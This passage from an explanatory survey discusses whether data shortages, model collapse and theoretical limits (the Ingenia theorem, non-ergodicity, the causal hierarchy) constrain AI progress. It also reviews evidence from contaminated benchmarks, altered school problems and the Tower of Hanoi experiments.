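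Other researchers replied that nobody has to throw the old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the outcome changes if each generation trains on the original data together with everything the earlier models have written. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the output of generation i is only a fraction 1/i of the pool, and its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/i². The total is then

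1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error, however many generations follow.

Later work has mostly confirmed the difference between replacement and accumulation but added conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacement leads to collapse when the data follow a bell curve, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But in an example from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies the type of model behind many image generators, errors still built up with 10% fresh data in each round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

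Checking the output is another safeguard. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong labeller supplies verified answers to questions a model generates. Each new model trains on all the verified data so far, starting from the same base model so that it does not inherit its predecessor's errors. A reliable check adds information from outside the loop, which the models in the Nature experiment never received.

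By October 2026, synthetic text had become a normal part of pretraining. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied the most common kind, in which a model rewrites a human document as, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. They started with 5 billion tokens of web text from before 2023 to exclude most machine-written pages. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on that text alone, then taught it to follow instructions using 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten.

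Without rewrites, the models got worse after about three passes through the text. Models trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best model trained on the originals alone at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. The best share of rewrites grew with the computing power used, rising from 13% to 71% for the largest model.

They also trained a 22-billion-parameter model on text of which 32% had been rewritten by SmolLM2, a much smaller model. The larger model predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training computation. A model trained partly on rewritten text can therefore outperform the model that rewrote it.

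These results are strong evidence against the claim that synthetic data inevitably ruins a model, but they do not contradict the Nature experiment. Roberts and colleagues tested one generation of rewriting, and every rewrite began with a human document, so the facts from those documents stayed in the data. The method gets more use out of existing text but adds no new subjects. Rewrites also helped less when the original text was higher quality.

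The web is harder to control because unlabeled machine-written pages mix with human ones. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. Developers can still use archives from before 2023, as Roberts and colleagues did, but these contain nothing about later events.

### Quality, coverage and the human-quality ceiling

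Forethought's analysis distinguishes three shortages that "running out of data" can refer to, which are shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means there are too few examples of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the examples exist but demonstrate a skill badly. A shortage of coverage means the data leave out a skill or subject altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory. Rewriting and repeating existing data help mainly with quantity.

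In *LittleLearner*, published in August 2026, Li, Zeller and colleagues tested how models perform on subjects missing from their training data. They filtered a large web data set down to 88 billion tokens that contain only what American schools teach up to the fifth grade, and trained models with up to 5 billion parameters on it. They then tested whether larger models, reinforcement learning and examples in the prompt would improve performance. All three helped on material the curriculum covered, but none helped meaningfully on subjects outside it. These are small models, and stronger ones may learn more from a prompt, but the result supports the sceptics' view that further training mostly brings out what a model already learned in pretraining.

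Forethought introduces the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can get from human experts or from things people have built. Until recently, developers improved their data by moving closer to this ceiling, first by filtering out bad web pages and then by paying specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Other companies turn real software into exercises where an AI model has to rebuild it.

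Above the ceiling, a model has nobody to copy, so it would have to produce better demonstrations than any it has seen. For example, it could think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor to give the same answer quickly. Forethought expects this to work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, and because reinforcement learning already produces some data above the ceiling. But Forethought expects progress to be slower above the ceiling than below it.

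Human data also covers new techniques poorly, a problem Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer, the network design they are built on, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If an AI system invents a successor, no such literature will exist. A person could learn the new design from a few papers, but a system that needs thousands of examples could not. It might match human researchers on well-documented techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. Developers could have the system write the missing tutorials, which would take time and computing power, or avoid promising techniques that it handles badly.

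Forethought considers a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems. It concludes that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. Its main reason is that the shortages would slow each step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with unlimited human data. If a shortage makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates.

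The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by a factor of 1.5 at every step, the same improvements would take 18 months each, and the acceleration would disappear. This could happen if checking a system's work became harder as the work moved further beyond what people understand, which is more likely in fields without automatic tests. The handicap could also shrink if a system learned to master new ideas from a few examples, because it would then face the paradigm tax only once. Forethought expects the handicap to shrink, but nobody has yet observed either outcome.

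Forethought answers the shortage of text by arguing that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so it doesn't need a growing supply of text. The evidence is weaker than this argument requires. Forethought concedes that much of the measured progress may have come from better data, and that it is unclear how far language models have improved at learning from few examples. The savings that Kim and colleagues found show room for improvement, at least in small models. Critics compare language models unfavorably with children, but the same comparison is Forethought's best evidence that a far more efficient way of learning exists, unless evolution supplied most of what children know.

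Forethought also points out that learning methods carry over to new fields better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both. An efficient method developed on programming and mathematics might therefore work for other jobs, and it would need little data for each. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would cover more than 300 years of experience.

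The analysis begins at the point where AI systems already match humans at AI research. Forethought thinks data shortages could cause significant delays before then. Programs are plentiful, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to create training data for each part of a researcher's job. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic in their Google DeepMind report, and suggest that systems may get past the shortage "relatively smoothly" by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

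## Theoretical arguments that learning from data cannot produce general intelligence

Forethought expects a shortage of data to slow AI development but not stop it. Some critics make the stronger claim that learning from data cannot produce general intelligence, however much data there is. They offer mathematical arguments that, if they were sound, would settle the dispute without any need to test models.

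Most of these critics accept that neural networks are flexible enough. According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they claim, and finds that surprisingly many are really about learnability. On this view, a computer could in principle produce language as well as a person does, and a network could represent the necessary program, but training would not find it with any feasible amount of data.

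### Empirical risk and true risk

Statistical learning theory studies when a program that does well on examples will also do well on new cases. Take n examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct output yᵢ, and a loss ℓ that measures how bad a wrong answer is. The empirical risk of a program f is its average loss on the examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The true risk is its expected loss on a new case (x, y) from the distribution D:

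R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The cross-entropy loss on a model's pretraining text is an empirical risk. Developers can measure it, but they care about the true risk, which they can only estimate.

If the examples come independently from D and the loss lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can be, for a program chosen before anyone looks at the examples:

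P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 3% of 10,000 random emails that its developer kept out of training. With ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. The filter's true error rate is therefore almost certainly between 1% and 5%.

Training complicates this because it picks the program that did best on the examples, and a bad program can do well by luck. The simplest correction is to multiply the right-hand side by the number of candidate programs. There are 2ᴷ programs of K bits, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to K, at about 870 per bit for ε = 0.02, though real networks usually need far fewer.

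All of this assumes that the new cases also come from D. If spammers change their wording next month, the guarantee on the filter's error rate weakens and may disappear. Let d be the total variation distance between the old mail and the new, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. The filter's true error rate can change by at most d, so if d is 0.04, it rises by no more than four percentage points. If the new mail is entirely unlike the old, d is 1 and the bound is useless. The filter might still work, for instance because the new messages link to the same fraudulent websites, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

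### The no-free-lunch theorem

Examples alone never determine the answer to a new case, so every learner needs a rule of its own for generalising from them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s as showing that all learning algorithms, whatever their rule, perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely.

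Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no facts, which gives eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for six of them. Suppose also that the remaining two labels are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both labels right in one of these four cases, one right in two of them, and neither right in the other. On average it gets one of the two right, the same as random guessing. A learner that looks for patterns therefore does no better on the unseen inputs than one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds.

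The result depends on treating all problems as equally likely, and almost all possible problems have no pattern. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million possible inputs, and there are 2^1,048,576 ways to label those inputs yes or no. Fewer than 2^1,000 of these labellings have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. A labelling picked at random is therefore almost certain to be noise, and the only way to learn it is to memorise it.

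The problems people want solved are not a random sample of this kind. Photographs have edges and surfaces, sentences have grammar, and planets follow laws. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that free lunches exist once a problem has more structure. A learner can then benefit from an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same local features everywhere in an image, which makes them easy to train on photographs. The continuous coordinates that Liu and colleagues gave their orbit models served the same purpose.

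The no free lunch theorem rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, including those where the data is pure noise. People are not such learners either. Whether the preferences built into today's networks suit the full range of human intellectual work depends on those networks and on the world, so averaging over all conceivable problems cannot determine it.

### The Ingenia theorem

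The most ambitious attempt at a proof is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, with Guest and colleagues. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. To make her task easier, they assume that her data contain no errors, that she can take samples at random, and that she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist.

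Each sample is a pair (s, b), in which s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, and b is something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The problem, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits such that, with probability at least δ(n),

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², Ingenia's program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

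Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, a polynomial such as n³ is a million, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Their proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

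- An efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the second case allows an advantage over a coin flip of only 1/2¹⁰⁰. The solver has to determine which case holds. Hirahara showed that this is not easy, even though the two cases are very different.

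Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. She could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give M the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, with K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times, because M may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin, and "chance" if it doesn't.

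M will eventually find a program that does better than random guessing if a perfect program exists, but can't find one if no program does better than random guessing. The procedure would almost always give the right answer in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so a fast method M cannot exist. Like other results of this type, the proof depends on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

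Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AGI is not inevitable, and predict that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

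The obstacle in the theorem is the time it takes to search for a program, not the supply of data. As the spam filter calculation showed, the number of samples needed to tell good K-bit programs from bad ones grows only in proportion to K. But there are 2ᴷ candidates to search through when nothing is known about where the good ones are.

### Whether the theorem covers human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap between the proof and the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the problem, but in the proof D is any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and M has to work on all of them.

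The reduction needs the second meaning, in which D can be anything, because it gives M the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could fail on those strings and still learn human behaviour well. The second meaning also includes cases designed to be hard, such as labels computed with a cryptographic hash. Under this meaning, the theorem amounts to the claim that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

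Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing the situations in the proof with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the behaviours with the photographs' labels. Every step of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no network can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, which networks have done well since 2012. It would equally rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

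The error is to apply a worst-case result to a particular case. Finding values that make a logical formula true is intractable in general, but a fast method exists for formulas with only two terms in every clause. A proof that a given formula is hard therefore has to use the features of that formula. Similarly, a proof that learning from data cannot produce AGI would have to use some fact that makes human behaviour hard to learn, and nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough for this.

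A defender could say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include what people write on the paper, the intermediate steps may make the task much easier to learn. If the data leave out the steps, some behaviour becomes unpredictable. For example, no learner can predict a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key. But this unpredictability, like that of the private number from 1 to 8, has no bearing on whether a machine can be generally intelligent.

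Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, but child development is some evidence that it is. Children become competent adults within a couple of decades, from limited experience. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, some computational process must achieve this in a feasible time. That process might depend on innate equipment that engineers will never discover, and children also act on the world instead of only receiving samples. But the obstacle would then be our ignorance of the right starting point rather than a mathematical barrier.

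The theorem also does not settle whether machines can learn to outperform people, which is what matters in the dispute about superintelligence. The goal in AI-by-Learning is a program that behaves as people do, not one that performs tasks well. Even if the proof is correct, a machine that cannot learn to behave like a person might still learn to perform tasks better than one.

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, warn psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds or for theories of the mind. In Radboud University's announcement of the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeats the earlier conclusion without qualification, saying that AI systems can never be trained to human-level cognition and that companies "won't even be able to get close", whatever resources they use. Repeating the result doesn't close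 the gap that Guerzhoy identified, because that would take an argument that human behaviour in particular is among the hard cases.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from natural history that if human language is the product of physical processes on Earth, and no physical process can feasibly produce a system with human-level language, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event. A third possibility is that producing such a system was never intractable. Evolution's success shows that general intelligence can arise, but it does not show that training on text will produce it, because evolution had billions of years and did not work by fitting a model to records of human behaviour.

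### Complex systems and the argument from non-ergodicity

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because science lacks the mathematics to describe the systems that produce intelligence, not because of limits on computing time. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument from an earlier book of theirs. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. A person in a natural and social environment is a complex system, one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such a system only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program will reproduce the system's behavior.

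The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average of that quantity over a long time in a single run equals its average over many parallel runs at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

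(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the rounds gains a factor of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 for every two rounds, which makes the typical factor per round

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

Typical wealth thus shrinks by about 5% a round. If a great many players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, their average wealth grows to about $13,150 because a few make enormous fortunes, but the median player is left with 52 cents. Only about 14% of players win the 56 or more rounds needed to come out ahead.

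This is a good warning against relying on averages, but a learner could easily learn the gamble from data. Anyone who watches 1,000 rounds will see wealth multiplied by 1.5 about half the time and by 0.6 the rest. From this, the observer can calculate the average wealth, the median wealth and the chance of ruin after any number of rounds. Wealth is non-ergodic, but a learner needs only the rule that changes it, and that rule stays the same.

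Other non-ergodic processes are just as easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, so the process is not ergodic. Yet after 20 tosses an observer can be practically certain which coin it is and predict the rest as well as anyone could.

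Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this. They write that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", and that its regularity is no reason to think that non-ergodic phenomena in general can be modelled as regular. That is fair, but the example then serves mainly to explain the term, and the claim that people and societies cannot be modelled has to rest on other grounds.

They move from non-ergodicity to statistical learning. If a process keeps changing, the data a model is used on will have a different distribution from its training data, so a low empirical risk provides "no guarantee as to future performance". They hold that this will always be true of human intelligence and its environment.

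This is right about the standard guarantee, but it doesn't show that a model must fail. When two distributions differ a little, a weaker guarantee still holds, as with the spam filter. When they differ a lot, the theory doesn't establish whether the model will succeed or fail. Weather is a changing, non-equilibrium system, yet forecasters can usefully predict it several days ahead. One of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of a non-ergodic system is a heated bottle of water. Nobody can follow its molecules, but an engineer can calculate quite accurately how long the water will take to boil.

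Landgrebe and Smith would call these partial models, and they accept that language models are partial models too. They think intelligence needs more because it depends on the functioning of the whole organism, and drugs or mental illness can disrupt it. But a chess program can beat any grandmaster without a model of the grandmaster's nervous system. The dispute is over whether partial models can do most intellectual work, and their argument assumes that such models cannot.

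The argument also seems to rule out human intelligence, since people too learn from the past and have no guarantee that a changing world will resemble their experience. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can nevertheless respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. As strict materialists, they also regard the brain as a wholly physical system. It follows that a physical system can cope with the shift between past and future, so the shift alone cannot rule out a machine that does the same.

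They need another difference between brains and computers, and they propose that nobody can write down an adequate model of a brain. Simulating one on a computer, they point out, would require the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are surely right that nobody will build AGI that way. But evolution produced brains without a mathematical theory of them, and training produces networks that their developers cannot describe in equations. The lack of a theory would rule out AGI only if someone needed the theory before the system could exist.

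Landgrebe and Smith end the paper by predicting that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, since most prompts of a few dozen words are new sequences and models answer them every day. A more charitable reading, that models will fail on new kinds of problem, can be tested. Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the paper criticising existing benchmarks, but they accept that flawed tests do not prove their thesis.

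### The causal hierarchy theorem

There is one thing that passive observation provably cannot supply in general, even when the world doesn't change and the data never run out. Suppose that half the patients with some disease take a herbal remedy, and that exactly those patients recover. In one possible world, the remedy cures the disease. In another, it does nothing, but half the patients have a mild form, and only they feel well enough to walk to the shop that sells it. The medical records are identical in both worlds:

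P(recovery | remedy) = 1

If a doctor gives the remedy to everyone, the results differ. All the patients recover in the first world, and half of them in the second. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, writes the probability of recovery when someone intervenes in this way as

P(recovery | do(remedy))

It is 1 in the first world and 1/2 in the second. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two worlds, because they would also lack the missing information.

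Pearl arranges causal questions in a hierarchy. The lowest level concerns what tends to occur together, the next what happens if someone intervenes, and the highest what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that perfect knowledge of one level is almost never enough to answer every question at the levels above it. "Almost never" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but are as rare among causal systems as whole numbers are among the points on a line.

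Extra assumptions can fill the gap. If the records also state how severe each case was, and a doctor knows that nothing else affects both who takes the remedy and who recovers, she can compare patients of equal severity and average over the levels of severity z:

P(recovery | do(remedy)) = Σ P(recovery | remedy, z) P(z)

This works only if some patients at each level took the remedy and others did not. She must also know that there is no other common cause, and she cannot learn this from the records.

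Pearl has argued that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions and that systems that only fit data cannot do this. Guerzhoy classifies this too as a claim about learnability, since nobody has argued that a network is unable to represent causes. The problem does arise when a model learns from records of other people's decisions. For example, if doctors give a strong drug to patients who look gravely ill, and the records omit how the patients looked, a model trained on those records will correctly predict that patients who receive the drug often die. A hospital that used this prediction to decide on treatment might withhold a drug that saves lives.

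Language models, however, learn from descriptions of interventions as well as records of what happened to occur together. Their training text includes reports of clinical trials and physics experiments, repair manuals, and forum posts in which someone changed one setting and the program started working. A trial report that gives recovery rates for patients randomly assigned the remedy contains an estimate of P(recovery | do(remedy)). The theorem still applies to the model's own data, since reading reports does not reveal what would happen if someone interfered with the writing of them, but the model can still learn the remedy's reported effects.

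This reply has limits, because the text covers only experiments that people have run and described, and journals publish successes more readily than failures. Writers also confuse correlation with causation, so a model has to learn which reports to trust. To predict the effects of an untested compound, the model must extrapolate from known mechanisms, as a pharmacologist would, and the predictions of both may prove wrong in a trial.

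A system that can act has another way to avoid this limit, because the theorem concerns what observation alone can establish. A program with access to a test server can switch off one service, see what breaks, and switch it back on. This gives it its own interventional data, even about systems that no one has written about. Doing this is much harder where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. For example, neither a human nor a machine advising a central bank can raise interest rates in a random half of the country to see what happens.

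## Performance on problems unlike the training data

Statistical learning theory neither guarantees success on new kinds of problems nor predicts failure, so researchers have to test models on them. This is difficult because almost nobody knows everything a model was trained on. A correct answer to a hard question may show skill, or the question may have appeared in the trillions of tokens of training text.

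Researchers try to distinguish understanding from recall in several ways. They change the names and numbers in a familiar problem, which makes no difference to anyone who understands it, or make a puzzle longer without changing its rules. They also keep test questions secret and invent games unlike any existing ones. These tests have shown models relying on recall, but faults in the tests caused some of the failures.

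### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. It is contaminated if a model met the problems or their answers in training. Suppose a model can solve half of all new problems of a certain kind, and has memorised the answers to 30% of the benchmark. Its score will be

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

and nothing in the score distinguishes it from a more capable model that memorised nothing.

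Landgrebe and Smith argue that contamination makes rising scores poor evidence of general ability. They cite a study in which researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models could guess what those options were. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. They also cite a review that covered 55 studies and found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

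SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 problems that programmers reported in real open-source software. A model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. Developers usually quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best models reached about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected code that worked. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

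Flawed tests lower a model's score and memorised solutions raise it. If none of the 82 flawed problems could be passed without memorisation, the highest score without it would be 83.6%, and a model at 80% would already be solving nearly everything solvable. But a model that has memorised the reference solution can pass even a test that rejects every other correct answer. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale might therefore reflect more memorisation rather than better programming. The 59.4% figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined problems that its model found difficult, where flaws are likely to be more common.

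Leading models scored about 23% at the release of SWE-bench Pro, a later test that uses code unavailable to the public. Comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking, but they note that the newer tasks are longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and how much is unknown.

### Altered school problems

In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies the school word problems in GSM8K. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Most of the more than 20 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, as we would expect if the models partly remembered the originals.

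For the best models, the drop was tiny. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 95% on both. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 95% will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

so a difference of a point or less means nothing.

Adding irrelevant information lowered scores much more. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. With such remarks added, GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 95% to 77%. One small model's score fell by 65 percentage points.

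Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Another explanation is that school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a solver might assume that the small kiwis should be left out. Children make similar mistakes, and the study had no human comparison group. Still, the question asked for the number of kiwis, and a careful reader would have counted them all. The smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that this weakness was already shrinking as reasoning models arrived, though it had not disappeared. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of participants in an August 2025 workshop that minor changes which do not trouble people could still disrupt AI models. The participants did not base this view on a new measurement, and the models they had in mind are now more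 than a year old.

### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Apple researchers published a second, more widely discussed paper in June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues. They gave models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 disks above it and afterwards move them again, so the shortest solution has

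M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

moves. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered without long reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but every model's score fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

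In a short reply, Alex Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move. At roughly ten tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks requires about 82,000 tokens, and the models could use only 64,000. Some answers included a statement that the model was stopping because the list was too long. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, but the scoring program counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. When Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the moves, rather than list the moves themselves, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

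Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated parts of the experiment. When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,500 tokens, so output limits don't explain all the failures.

Compounding errors of the kind LeCun described would explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight, and almost never with ten. It is harder to explain this way why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the 31-move Tower of Hanoi in the Apple tests but failed an 11-move river crossing puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and the river crossing is less common, which suggests that familiarity mattered more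 than length.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which took more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system chose each move by a vote among several answers. The researchers supplied the solution method, so the result does not show that the model could discover one, but it does show that a language model can carry out a long procedure reliably within such a system.

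### The Novelty Horizon

The Tower of Hanoi is over a century old and the program that solves it is a standard exercise, so these experiments test reliability more than novelty. To test novelty, a researcher first needs to define it. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, offer a formal definition. A task lies beyond a model's novelty horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

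- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations the model learned do not contain.
- It depends on information that appeared after the training data ended.

Kimuya and colleagues argue that a language model can only interpolate within the convex hull of its training data, and that its performance collapses outside that region. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For two points, it is the line segment between them, and for three, it is usually a triangle.

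A case can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still be easy. Suppose a spam filter receives 20 yes-or-no facts about each email. Each possible combination of facts is then a corner of a 20-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is an average of other corners, so any combination missing from the training data lies outside the hull. A simple filter that counts suspicious words can still classify many of these emails correctly. Whether a language model's task lies outside the hull also depends on how a researcher represents the task as points, which the definition doesn't specify.

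Kimuya and colleagues also treat "beyond the horizon" as equivalent to "the model cannot reliably perform the task", which makes the general claim true by definition. If a model succeeded at a task that seemed new, the task would count as within the horizon. They add that better benchmark scores would not show that a model had crossed the horizon unless the developers had also changed the model's design.

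Their experiment used a short circuit containing diodes, components that hold the voltage near a certain level. They asked "a GPT-5.2 class model" to write a program that generates data for the circuit. In one version, the model received only the nominal voltages and currents, and in another, the full procedure and a list of components. They then compared both sets of data with real measurements.

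The invented data looked wrong in several ways. In the real circuit, separate sensor noise in the voltage and the current caused an average mismatch with Ohm's law of about 0.006 ohms. In the model's data, the mismatch was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is only rounding error, because the model's program calculated one quantity from the other. Even with the full instructions, the program kept all voltages below 0.3 volts, although the diodes act above that level. It also produced far too many extreme values.

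The version without instructions is weak evidence, since a model that hasn't been told about the diodes can't include them. The version with instructions exposed a real failure, but the errors were largely in the behaviour of a sensor and in familiar physics, since the equation for a diode is in any electronics textbook. Kimuya and colleagues tested one model on one kind of circuit, gave it no measurements to learn from, and did not give an engineer the same instructions for comparison. Their results are a good reason not to use a model's invented numbers as laboratory data, but they don't support the title's general claim that language models fail beyond their training distribution.

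### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

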